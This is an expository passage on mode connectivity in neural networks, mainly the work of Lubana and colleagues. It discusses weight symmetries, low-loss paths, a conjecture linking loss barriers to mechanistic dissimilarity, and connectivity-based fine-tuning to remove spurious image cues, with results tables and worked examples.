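A barrier between two networks does not prove that they work differently, because two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier on every path between them. In the network f = a·b·x, for example, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give f = x. Any path between them, straight or curved, must pass through a = 0 because a changes sign, and at that point the output is zero for every input. On the straight line, this happens at the midpoint, (0, 0).

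Attribution along the straight line is also misleading here. The output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1, and each weight's contributions cancel, giving it a score of 0. But resetting either weight of the second network alone to its value in the first would change the output from x to −x.

Flipping both signs is a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the function the same. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections is another. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number is also a symmetry. A barrier is evidence of a real difference only if it remains after researchers remove such symmetries.

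Spare capacity can also remove a barrier. With a second hidden unit, the function becomes f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. Suppose the first unit has weights (1, 1), the second is unused with weights (0, 0), and we want to bring the first unit to (−1, −1):

1. Move a₂ from 0 to −1 while b₂ is 0.
2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 and, at the same rate, b₂ from 0 to −1.
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1 while b₁ is 0.
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 and, at the same rate, raise b₂ from −1 to 0.
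5. Move a₂ back to 0.

The output equals x at every point on this path. The calculation first moves to the spare unit, then the first unit's weights change while that unit has no effect on the output, and finally the calculation moves back to the first unit.

A network can exchange one feature for another in a similar way. The earlier models f = x₁ and g = x₂, for data in which the two features are always equal, both have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every point (1 − t, t) on the straight line between these weights gives the right answer on all the data, so the loss stays at zero. But for an altered input such as (0, 1), the output changes from 0 to 1 along this line. A low-loss path, straight or curved, therefore shows only that the loss on the chosen data stays low while the weights change, not that the networks at its ends use the same features.

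### Mechanisms as shared invariances

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) studies whether low-loss paths join image classifiers that use different cues. The paper assumes that independent attributes, such as shape and background, determine each image. A network is invariant to an attribute if randomising it, while holding the others fixed, does not raise the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

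This definition comes close to causal reliance, and it uses patterns people can name instead of pixels. But it covers only whether a network depends on an attribute, not how much. Two networks that use both shape and background count as similar even if one relies mostly on shape and the other mostly on background. The result also depends on which attributes the researcher lists.

Lubana and colleagues added cues to standard image datasets to get networks that differed in known ways. In one version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the position of a 3 × 3-pixel box indicates the class. In another dataset, called Dominoes, each photograph is joined to a picture of clothing, and the type of clothing indicates the class. Networks learn such simple cues more readily than the contents of the photograph. The researchers could then remove the cue, randomise it, or keep it and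 swap the photograph.

Researchers found curved low-loss paths between a network that used the box and one that ignored it, but found no straight ones, even after rearranging the hidden units to match as well as possible. Networks along the curves differed in accuracy when the researchers removed or randomised the box, so the mechanism changed along the path.

An earlier theorem by Simsek and colleagues explains why such curves exist. A zero-loss path joins any two networks that fit the data perfectly, provided each layer has at least one more unit than a perfect fit needs and the units meet certain smoothness conditions. The proof does not depend on which features the two networks use, so for networks this large, a curved path between them is no evidence that they share features.

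### What a barrier on the straight line implies

Straight paths may be more informative. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks have no straight low-loss path between them, even after accounting for symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Their main evidence comes from networks trained on images with cues and then fine-tuned on images without them. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually remained connected to the original by a straight low-loss path and still depended on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped depending on the cue. They also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found that text models without a straight low-loss path between them generalised differently.

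The main text allows for all architectural symmetries, but the experiments correct only for the order of the hidden units. Lubana and colleagues argue that other symmetries are unlikely to matter, because training tends to balance weight sizes across successive layers and so rarely produces networks that differ only by rescaling. Sign flips like the one in f = a·b·x are not a symmetry of ReLU units. Both arguments are reasonable for the networks they tested, but finding the best order of the units is computationally intractable, so they used an approximate search. A barrier that remains after this search may disappear with a better ordering.

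They also prove, for simple networks with one hidden layer, that two networks relying on attributes of different complexity cannot have a straight low-loss path between them. This is the converse of the conjecture that networks without such a path must rely on different attributes. Proving the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same invariances always have such a path after reordering their units.

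That is not true of every pair of networks that fit the data. Consider two networks of the form f = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x), where x has two coordinates and u and v are the weights of the two hidden units:

- The first has u = (1, 1) and v = (0, 0).
- The second has u = (1, −1) and v = (−1, 1).

Suppose the data contain only four inputs, and the right answer is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Both networks are correct on all four, so they respond identically to any intervention that turns one of these inputs into another. They differ on other inputs (for (1, 1), they give 2 and 0), but the definition of a mechanism does not cover inputs that the data-generating process cannot produce. Yet the network halfway between them outputs 0.5 for (0, 1), and exchanging the two hidden units of one network only moves the error to (1, 0). The conjecture can therefore hold only for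 a narrower class of networks, such as those that training tends to find, which Lubana and colleagues mainly have in mind.

### Removing a cue by creating a barrier

The conjecture suggested a way to stop a network from using an unwanted cue, called connectivity-based fine-tuning. The method takes a network that relies on the cue and trains it on a small set of clean images, with two terms added to the usual loss. The barrier term raises the loss on images with the cue near the middle of the straight line between the original weights and the new ones. The invariance term brings the network's average internal representation of each class's images with the cue closer to the average for those without it.

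Lubana and colleagues tested this with 2,500 clean images, after training on 47,500 others. The table shows percentage accuracy when 80 per cent of the 47,500 training images contained the cue. A network that ignores the cue should have the same accuracy in the first three columns and chance accuracy, about 10 per cent, in the last.

| Dataset and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random photograph |
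|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, without barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, without invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| Dominoes, ordinary fine-tuning | 74.1 | 95.7 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Dominoes, connectivity-based | 70.8 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 11.9 |
| Dominoes, without barrier term | 74.5 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
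| Dominoes, without invariance term | 71.3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 6.9 |

Networks given ordinary fine-tuning did well on clean images but still depended on the cue, which testing on clean images alone would not have revealed. The full method almost eliminated this dependence on both datasets, but it was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With the cue in 90 per cent of the training images, the fine-tuned network classified 28.5 per cent of images correctly without the cue and 72.9 per cent with it, so the claim of complete invariance does not hold on CIFAR-100.

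The barrier term alone nearly achieved the goal on CIFAR-10. On Dominoes, it produced a network that was right only 20 per cent of the time when the cue was correct, compared with 71 per cent without a cue. That network had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the class it indicated, so it still relied on the cue, but through a different mechanism from the original network, as the conjecture predicts. A barrier therefore does not show that a network has stopped using a feature, because the network may only have changed how it uses it.

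### Averaging over networks of equal loss

Nearby networks can also help explain a single one. *Geometrically Guided Saliency Maps* introduces two methods, one of which, Geometric Ensemble Gradients, samples networks of equal loss close to the trained one and combines their attribution maps. In tests on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, both methods produced maps that looked clearer and scored better than those from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

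Combining maps can remove noise that is specific to one setting of the weights, but networks with equal loss may not use the same features. As with averages over retrained models, the combined map describes the group and not necessarily the deployed network. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the same loss with weights (1, 0) as with (0.8, 0.2). Averaging their maps gives x₂ some credit even if the deployed network has weights (1, 0) and does not use x₂.
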